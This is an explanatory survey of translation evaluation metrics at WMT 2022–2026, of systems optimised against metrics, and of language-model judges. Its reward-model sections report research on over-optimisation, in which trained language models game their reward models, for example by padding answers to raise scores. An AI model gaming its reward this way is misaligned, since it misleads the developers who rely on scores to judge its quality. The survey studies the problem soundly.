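COMETKiwi failed to detect some errors. French typography requires a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, but COMETKiwi gave the same score with and without it, because its tokeniser discards the difference. It also scored a German translation that filled in a deliberate blank higher than one that correctly left it empty. Hämmerl and colleagues changed the tokeniser and added 5,000 artificial examples of such errors. On their test of these errors, accuracy rose from 45% to 90% on company data and from 30% to 86% on public data.

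The artificial examples were made with the same rules as the test, so the metric's high accuracy shows that it learned those rules, not that it would notice other kinds of error. Adding these examples to its training also made it somewhat worse at predicting which version real editors preferred, perhaps because the editors don't apply the rules consistently. For a simple rule, such as copying a seven-digit number correctly, a separate automatic check may be more reliable than training the metric to apply it.

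## Do trained metrics keep their lead as translation systems change?

Translation systems improve every year and make new kinds of mistakes, so a trained metric always has to score systems that weren't covered by the human ratings it was trained on. WMT's yearly evaluations measure how well trained metrics do this.

From 2022 to 2024, trained metrics led the main results, which covered three language pairs each year. In 2023, a version of COMET-22 averaged 0.768 over ten tests, compared with 0.754 for YiSi-1 and 0.694 for chrF. YiSi-1 isn't fitted to human ratings, so much of COMET's lead over chrF may have come from comparing meanings, as YiSi-1 also does, rather than characters. In 2024, MetricX-24 was one of the three best metrics, according to Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*.

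For 2025, Lavie and colleagues made the test harder in several ways. They covered 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. The segments were difficult paragraphs, selected by a program that predicts difficulty from the source text alone. About 20 systems translated each text. Annotators used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. They rated only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF.

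### The two measures

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) measures agreement on whole systems. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and about 0.5 if the ratings can't separate them. The same test on the metric's scores gives another p-value. Then

SPA = 1 − mean of |p_human − p_metric| over all pairs of systems.

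If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.10, the pair scores 0.92. If the metric's is 0.90, the pair scores 0.12. When the human ratings can't separate two systems (p = 0.50) but the metric strongly favours one (p = 0.01), the pair scores 0.51. Plain pairwise accuracy would score each pair as 1 or 0.

Tie-calibrated accuracy measures agreement on single segments, and compares only translations of the same source text. For each pair, the rater prefers one translation or scores both the same, and the metric is right if it does likewise:

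accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs.

Metrics such as chrF almost never produce two identical scores. The measure therefore treats scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, using the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. This can turn close scores into ties, but it can't separate scores that are already equal.

Lavie and colleagues included a metric that uses only the source text. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it predicts a tie for every pair. Its accuracy of 0.193 implies that raters scored the two translations equally in about 19% of pairs. Picking a winner at random in every pair would therefore give an accuracy of about 0.40.

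### The reversal

These averages cover the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Metric | Fitted to ratings | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | No | Yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | No | Yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | No | Yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | Yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | Yes | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| COMETKiwi | Yes | No | 0.484 | 0.526 |
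| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | No | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4, prompted | No | No | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Source text only | Yes | No | 0.193 | 0.509 |

At segment level, chrF gets only 15 more pairs per thousand right than COMET-22, a gap of 0.015. The gap between the two metrics is much larger when they compare whole systems, at 0.080.

COMETKiwi did worst of the real trained metrics in the table. It was one of the best reference-free metrics in 2022, but three years later, at the system level, it barely beat the metric that ignores the translation. Another deliberately limited metric, which uses the translation but not the source, beat COMETKiwi at both levels (0.494 and 0.572).

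Claude 4 was among the best at ranking systems, but its segment-level score is lower than random guessing would get. This is probably because language models often give several translations the same round number, and the segment-level measure counts each tie as an error if the rater had a preference. Part of the language models' poor segment-level result may therefore come from how the measure treats ties. Ties don't help explain COMET's result, because its scores are rarely equal.

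BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 need a reference translation. English–Italian and English–Maasai had no references, but MetricX-25 was still near the top at segment level, with 0.514 against 0.528 for the best entrant and 0.496 for GPT-4.1. It did much worse at system level, with 0.583 against a best score of 0.764.

### Which explanations did the organisers test?

The new results could have come from using soft pairwise accuracy, which also averages segment scores in a way that isn't technically correct for BLEU and chrF. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the system-level comparison with plain pairwise accuracy. chrF fell from 0.789 to 0.783, COMET-22 fell from 0.709 to 0.701, and GPT-4.1 didn't change, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the system-level result. They didn't check the segment-level result this way, though the reversal there was narrower and a different measure could more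 easily change the order.

They also looked at reference quality. Raters placed the reference alone in the top group in five language pairs, but around the middle in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. System-level agreement was lower with the poor references than with the good ones, by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22. Poor references therefore can't explain why chrF won, but good ones may be part of the explanation, since chrF's lead over COMET-22 was 0.109 larger with them.

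But the two groups of language pairs differ in other ways too. Several reference-free language models agreed better with raters on the pairs with poor references, by as much as 0.20. Lavie and colleagues expected this, but a bad reference can't help a model that never uses it, so the improvement more likely comes from the languages. Small models have learned from much more Russian, Chinese and German text than Estonian or Icelandic. The drop for chrF could also partly reflect the languages.

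The organisers' third test left out systems that developers had probably optimised against metrics. This closed most of COMET-22's system-level gap to chrF, but COMET-22 still trailed. An unusual group of raters doesn't explain the gap, as the earlier comparison of two sets of ratings showed.

### Which explanations remain guesses?

Lavie and colleagues didn't test their other suggestions (fewer, longer and harder segments, and more languages), and some are more convincing than others.

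Having fewer segments makes every result noisier. It gives no obvious advantage to metrics that aren't fitted to ratings.

Length might matter because most of the older ratings are for single sentences. A paragraph also gives chrF more text over which harmless differences in wording can cancel out, as they do when BLEU is computed over a whole test set. But Juraska and colleagues note that WMT's evaluation had used document-level segments for two years, and trained metrics still led in 2024. SEGALE-QE, another 2025 entrant, extended MetricX by splitting each paragraph into sentences and averaging their separate scores. It reached 0.509 at segment level, compared with 0.524 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25. If length were the main problem, we would expect splitting to help, though this isn't a controlled comparison.

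The range of languages is a more likely explanation. In the *Omnilingual MT* results, trained metrics lost most of their lead when the target language was low-resource, as several of WMT's new languages are. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of YiSi-1's largest system-level leads over COMET-22 was for English–Japanese, and Japanese is well resourced.

Harder texts could have the same effect as unfamiliar subject matter if the program chose slang or fragments that rarely appear in older ratings. WMT's decision to rate only the texts with the most varied translations may also have mattered, although the organisers don't list it as a cause. When two translations are nearly identical, chrF can do little more than count the characters that differ, while a trained metric may detect that one changed word reverses the meaning. Leaving out such texts may have removed cases where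 trained metrics do best. Comparing the metrics on the other half of the texts would test this, but it would require new ratings.

### What was MetricX-25 trained to predict?

Most of the 2025 ratings used ESA, which WMT had introduced only a year earlier, so the type of rating might also have disadvantaged trained metrics. MetricX-25 is a good test of this because its developers prepared for ESA ratings.

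Juraska and colleagues started from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and replaced its text generation with a layer that outputs one number. They then trained it in two stages:

- The first stage used DA ratings from 2015 to 2023, normalised to remove differences between raters.
- The second stage used equal amounts of raw DA ratings and MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023. The input included a label saying which type of score to predict.

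Both stages also included a few artificial examples of errors that are rare in the real data, such as fluent translations of some other text. The developers kept the 2024 ESA ratings for validation, which left none for training. They therefore labelled the DA ratings "ESA", since both types run from 0 to 100. To give the network a single scale, they converted these scores to MQM's range of 0 to 25 penalty points, where a DA score of 80 becomes 5. They converted the predictions back afterwards.

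They tested several ways of training on the 2024 data. The table gives segment-level accuracy for versions that use references.

| Ratings used for training | English–German, MQM | Japanese–Chinese, MQM | Nine pairs, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 0.504 | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| MQM only | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.542 |
| Both, with labels | 0.547 | 0.562 | 0.549 |
| DA first, then both with labels | 0.557 | 0.582 | 0.551 |

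The version trained only on DA did clearly worse on German MQM ratings, while the one trained only on MQM did only slightly worse on ESA. Training on both, with each rating labelled by type, worked about as well on each type as training on the matching type alone. Juraska and colleagues ran each version once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

The submitted metric had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.876 on the nine language pairs with error span annotation (ESA) in 2024, so the mismatch between direct assessment (DA) and ESA is unlikely to have caused its poor result in 2025. That year, its average over the 14 language pairs with references was 0.711. Its segment-level accuracy fell much less, from 0.549 to 0.530. The 2024 figures may be slightly too high, because the developers used that year's data to choose among versions of the model. The languages also changed between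 the two years. Still, a developer who relied on the 2024 validation would have expected far better rankings of the 2025 systems.

### Can metrics detect a broken translation?

Some of the 2025 systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic, mixed languages when it asked for Bhojpuri, or used Latin letters when it asked for Serbian in Cyrillic. WMT had used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, and those metrics hadn't flagged any major problems.

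The metrics differed widely in how well they identified catastrophic translations, meaning those rated below 10 out of 100. These are their F1 scores.

| Metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
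| Source text only | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The bottom row gives a baseline. A metric that flags every translation has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of translations that are catastrophic, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). An F1 of 76% corresponds to a p of about 0.61, so roughly three in five of the rated Arabic translations may have been catastrophic, which would make a high F1 easy to reach.

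Juraska and colleagues included the language and country in MetricX-25's input, partly so that the metric could handle dialects. This should help with Arabic, but the metric still scored only one point above the baseline, perhaps because its training ratings had few examples of good translations into the wrong dialect.

chrF was much worse than COMET-22 at detecting catastrophic Serbian translations and about the same for Arabic, so the results don't support the idea that these failures explain chrF's success in 2025. But the test uses one threshold for all source texts, while segment-level accuracy compares translations of the same text. chrF could therefore still have ranked the broken translations last. A Serbian translation in Latin letters, for example, shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference.

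Lavie and colleagues chose each metric's threshold to maximise F1 on the test data itself. A company that had to choose a threshold in advance would probably detect fewer broken translations or raise more false alarms.

### Did the reversal last?

In 2026 the trained metrics did not regain a clear lead. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new family of translation models from Tencent, reproduces some of the organisers' results, averaged over eight translation directions.

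| Metric | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET, largest version | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF at segment level and behind it at system level. xCOMET, which is newer and much larger than COMET-22, trailed chrF at both levels. But BERTScore, which is also untrained, was just behind chrF at segment level in 2025 and far behind it in 2026. The results in *Hy-MT3* don't include a MetricX model, so they show that these older trained metrics had no clear lead over chrF, but they don't show that newly trained ones would also lack one.

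The language models now lead at both levels, but the segment-level measure also changed. WMT adopted Pairwise Difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced. For pairs of translations of the same text, it correlates the differences in human ratings with the differences in metric scores, so large differences count more than small ones.

In an invented example, a rater scores three translations 90, 85 and 20, a language model scores them 90, 90 and 30, and a string metric scores them 50, 60 and 45. The language model and the string metric each get two of the three pairs right, so they have the same tie-calibrated accuracy. With each pair counted in both directions, the new measure gives the language model 1.00 and the string metric 0.71, because the language model missed only a five-point difference.

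The models were also newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, so we can't tell how much of their segment-level improvement came from the change in measure. The system-level measure stayed the same, and language models led on it in both years.

The human ratings and references changed as well. Annotators saw three translations side by side, and WMT planned to use corrected machine translations or automatically selected translations as references. Such a reference could favour systems that resemble the one it came from, particularly under a metric that counts matching characters.

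Entrants had almost no earlier ratings of this kind to tune on. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe one way to deal with this. Their language-model judge needed a threshold above which a translation counts as free of errors. They preferred a prompt whose agreement with older ratings stayed high over a wide range of thresholds, even if another prompt had slightly higher agreement at its best threshold. This was meant to keep their threshold working if the new raters were somewhat harsher or more lenient.

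## What happens when systems are optimised against the metric?

Most of the agreement figures so far come from translations that nobody had selected by metric score. But many developers now use metrics to build their systems. Some have a system produce many candidate translations and keep the one with the highest score (reranking). Others use the score as a reward in training. Both methods favour good translations, but they also favour translations that the metric scores too high.

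### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose the true quality of a system's candidate translations of a sentence is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The metric's score is the true quality plus an unrelated, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. On randomly chosen candidates, the scores average 60, the same as true quality, and their correlation with true quality is 0.71.

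Now the system produces n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Write e_n for the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, σ_q for the spread of true quality and σ_e for the spread of the error. The expected gains are

metric gain = e_n × √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

true gain = metric gain × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the formula behind the second line for this kind of error. The fraction of the metric's gain that is real equals the squared correlation between the metric and true quality, which is one half in this example.

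| Candidates per sentence | Metric score of the one kept | Its true quality | Its true quality if some candidates have a rewarded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 68 | 64 | 63 |
| 10 | 82 | 71 | 66 |
| 100 | 95 | 78 | 41 |

If the metric's errors are purely random, reranking always helps, but the metric exaggerates the improvement. A worse system can therefore outscore a better one. For example, a system that keeps the best of ten candidates scores 82 when its true quality is 71, while a system that doesn't rerank scores 75, which is its true quality. A larger test set won't correct this, because the reranked system's expected score is too high on every sentence.

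The last column adds a rare flaw. One candidate in 100 has a true quality of 20, but the metric scores it above all the others. In a random sample this would hardly affect pairwise accuracy, but the chance that a set contains a flawed candidate is 10% with ten candidates and 63% with 100. As the set grows, true quality therefore rises at first and then falls far below where it started, while the metric score keeps rising.

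### Metric-tuned systems at WMT 2025

In WMT's 2025 translation task, 11 of the 36 teams reported using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, according to Kocmi and colleagues. MBR decoding reranks candidate translations without a human reference. It scores each candidate against the others as if they were references, and keeps the one with the highest average score.

The next table shows the results when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The figures are soft pairwise accuracies over the 14 language pairs with references.

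| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Translation text only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The gap between COMET-22 and chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016 on the smaller set of systems. That set doesn't seem to have been easier to rank in general, since chrF and YiSi-1 hardly changed. COMETKiwi improved much less than COMET-22, so tuning explains little of COMETKiwi's poor result.

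The biggest improvement was for the metric that uses only the translation. Developers are unlikely to have optimised their systems for it. But like COMET, it was trained on WMT ratings, so the tuned systems may have picked up features of wording that many trained metrics reward.

The organisers had to use each system's type to judge whether it was likely to be tuned, and a commercial service could use metrics without saying so. They didn't repeat the segment-level comparison, so we don't know how much tuning contributed to chrF's lead there.

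### The automatic ranking and the human one

WMT also ranked the translation systems twice in 2025, first with metrics and then with human ratings. For most languages, the metric ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from three trained metrics (xCOMET, MetricX-24 and COMETKiwi) with two scores from prompted language models. Kocmi and colleagues warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to rerank their candidate translations.

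Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and from a prompted language model. In the human ranking, it had the best average of any machine system only for English–Korean, where its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significant.

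The scores for English–Czech show where the two rankings diverged. Laniqo is a system that reranked its candidates using MBR decoding and reference-free metrics.

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Laniqo |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.608 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.643 |
| MetricX-24 (nearer 0 is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 | −6.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 89.4 | 91.5 | 69.9 |
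| Command A, prompted | 83.7 | 83.8 | 67.3 |
| Human rating | 87.1 | 88.7 | 66.1 |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while the raters and both language models put Gemini slightly ahead. The disagreement is clearer for Laniqo, which had the second-highest xCOMET score of all the systems but a human rating more than 20 points below Gemini's. Combining five scores into one automatic ranking didn't fully correct this, as Laniqo still placed just ahead of Claude 4, which raters scored 13.5 points higher.

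Not every large difference between the rankings is due to optimisation. For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, probably because of the dialect errors that the metrics did not detect.

### Does it help to use several metrics?

Systems at WMT differ in many ways besides their use of metrics. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, isolated the effect of selection by comparing different ways of choosing a translation from the same system. They generated 128 candidates for each source text and chose among them with various metrics. They also generated a greedy translation without any metric, by taking the most probable next token at each step.

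The metric used for selection overestimated the quality of the chosen translations, as we would expect, but so did other neural metrics. Human raters generally found translations selected by a single metric no better than the greedy ones. Selecting with a combination of metrics gave better results.

We can extend the earlier example to see why a combination helps and what limits it. If k metrics have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, averaging the metrics reduces the error variance to

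σ_e² × (c + (1 − c)/k).

With one metric, keeping the best of ten candidates raised true quality by 10.9 points. With four metrics whose errors are unrelated, the gain is 13.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the gain is only 11.8, and more metrics would barely help. Trained metrics are probably closer to the correlated case, because developers fit them to many of the same ratings and often start from similar encoders.

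Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The study by Kovacs and colleagues suggests that this precaution isn't enough, because switching to another neural metric can leave much of the bias in place.

### Reward models

Developers of general language models face the same problem with reward models, which are neural networks fitted to human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the network's scores r so that

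P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If response A scores 1 higher than response B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instead of training the language model, developers can generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score, as in reranking.

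Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Human comparisons are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to fit smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

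They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model's responses had moved from its original ones. If π₀(y) is the original probability of response y and π(y) the new one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

With d = √KL, the gold score above its starting point was approximately

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

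where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

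Random error like that in the first example can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was fitted to. For example, if longer answers were always better in the fitting data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The gold model is a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. The gold model's errors may also resemble those of the smaller models, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

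Some training methods learn from preferences without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't remove it.

### How much can more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

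√min(log M, K).

The reasoning is similar to the best-of-n example. The expected best of N independent normal values is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so they can't support a larger gain than choosing the best of those. Limiting divergence to K also caps the gain, in proportion to √K. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation, and optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

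Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, smaller reward models with up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If it holds more generally, the returns from extra data diminish quickly, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%.

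The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so a comparison provides no information about similar responses. Real reward models, however, generalise to similar responses. The formula's close fit to the experimental results is therefore better evidence for it than the derivation, but a model supplied the preferences in those experiments.

### Does a reward model's accuracy predict the result?

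Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a benchmark, meaning how often it scores the better of two responses higher. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that this accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model works for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results, which also depended on the training setup. The paper advises developers to reproduce a top reward model's training recipe within their own setup rather than use the model itself.

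*R-Align* (2026) shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well it works in training. It compared two language models used as reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. It used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, however, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

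*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, didn't necessarily produce a better language model, and that the reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more. When trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward by writing longer answers. When trained with a 72-billion-parameter one, it kept the length of its answers much more stable and did better on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended responses, even after a correction for style.

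Accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward model will work under optimisation, because it counts every wrong comparison equally. For example, one reward model might misorder 20% of pairs at random, while another misorders only 10%, but always by scoring a padded answer above a concise one. The second is more accurate, but a language model can learn to exploit it by padding every answer, whereas the first model's errors have no consistent pattern to exploit.

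*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures of accuracy that account for how much harm each error does in training. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores predict the results of best-of-n and reinforcement learning better than other benchmarks do. Such correlations depend on which language models and training methods the researchers tried, so the benchmark could mislead someone with a different setup.

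### When optimisation does help

Optimising for a metric can still be useful in moderation, despite the risk of over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. For translation, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reports direct evidence from human raters. Their ratings improved significantly when MBR decoding with BLEURT, a trained metric, replaced the usual search for the most probable translation.

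WMT's 2025 results also include some successes. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system that used MBR decoding and reference-free metrics, had the highest human rating for English–Chinese, above both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in the category for small open models in 10 language pairs, even though the automatic ranking had overrated it. We can't tell how much the metrics contributed, because nobody rated versions of these systems built without them.

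The success with BLEURT seems to conflict with Kovacs and colleagues' finding that selection by a single metric generally didn't help, but the candidates in the later study may have differed less in quality. In the first example, true quality had a standard deviation of 10, and keeping the highest-scoring of ten candidates raised it by 10.9 points. If that standard deviation is only 3 and the metric's error stays the same, the metric score still rises by 16 points, but true quality rises by only 1.3. As translation systems become more consistent, selection by the same metric may therefore improve true quality less, even if the metric's errors don't grow.

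## Do language models used as judges avoid the problem?

A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to rate an output or to choose between two. The prompt contains the task, the output and a description of what makes an output good, which may be one sentence or a detailed rubric (a list of criteria, often with an explanation of each score). The judge doesn't have to be trained for the task, so it may seem to avoid the problem of fitting a metric to one kind of data and using it on another.

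The judge can write its score as text, or developers can calculate one from the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores. If z_k is the model's raw value for the score k, then

P(k) = e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(z_j), and the expected score is Σ k·P(k).

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, its expected score is 4.4. Expected scores are rarely equal, so using them avoids many of the ties that occur with whole-number scores.

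### Where human ratings come in

Human judgements can influence a language model judge's scores in at least four ways. The first is RLHF, which usually fits the model to human preferences before anyone uses it as a judge.

Developers can also fit the wording of the prompt to human ratings. One method in *PromptOps*, by Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), has a stronger model read rated examples and write twelve rubrics, six new and six revised from the current one. The judge tries all twelve and the current prompt on the same rated cases, and the developers keep whichever makes the judge agree best with people. This is the same kind of search that Meteor's developers ran, except that the parameter is a piece of text.

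Developers can also tune the choice of examples in the prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues add, remove or replace one example at a time and check whether agreement improves. Early in the search, they sometimes accept a worse set to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

Finally, developers can calibrate the scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a fixed set of human-rated conversations, standardising its scores as researchers do with individual raters, and rescaling them to the human mean and standard deviation. If human ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, a judge's score of 85 becomes 70. This makes scores from different judges more comparable, but it can't correct how a judge ranks the outputs.

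Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, change the judge's ranking by training a small correction to its internal state. This raised a small judge's average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. They fitted and tested the correction on different parts of the same collections, which is an easier test than using new collections. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) still lists calibration across tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

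### A test on 20 datasets

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 language models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions as the raters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the agreement between a single rater and the combined ratings, where Bavaresco and colleagues could estimate it.

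| What the judge rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Best of six models | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 | – |
| Instruction following, adversarial cases | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning in maths solutions | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.83 | – |
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
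| News summaries (SummEval) | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.54 | – |
| English–German translation, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translation, 2023 | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.23 | – |

GPT-4o's average correlation on the graded datasets was 0.50, but this average is a poor guide to its correlation on any one task. Even for the same task and language pair, its correlation was 0.63 on one year's translations and 0.22 on another's.

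The models sometimes refused to rate unsafe material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing answers with random ones. Random answers would pull kappa towards zero but wouldn't make it negative, so the models did tend to disagree with the raters on DICES.

On the graded datasets, every model agreed better with lay raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that lay raters may rely more on surface features, as language models might. But the lay and expert ratings come from different datasets, so the experts may have rated harder tasks. One safety dataset has separate expert and crowd ratings, and GPT-4o's kappa was about the same with both (−0.20 and −0.22).

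Asking the models to reason first, adding examples and rewording the prompts produced no systematic improvement.

### What has changed with newer models?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between chatbot answers. JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, contains pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct. RewardBench contains pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Some of the kappas are below.

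| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models became much better at identifying correct answers on JudgeBench but hardly better at predicting experts' preferences on MT-Bench. Disagreement among the experts may limit the MT-Bench scores. The ranking of judges also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so these judges might do better in normal use.

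They also warn that raw agreement is misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie.

Language models used as judges agree with people most when the question is well defined. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers into three defined categories and agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three rubrics using the same items, judges and people. On the most verifiable rubric, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people, compared with 58% and 66% on the two subjective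 rubrics. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed rubric raised a judge's correlation with finance experts from 0.20 to 0.62, although the judge still scored the work too generously.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes, more favourably, that well-prompted judges match or exceed the level of human agreement even on subjective questions. Some of that evidence compares both the judge and a single rater with the consensus of several raters. A judge can agree with the consensus more closely than the single rater does because one person's ratings are noisy, as happened with translation metrics. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result and advises caution for this reason.

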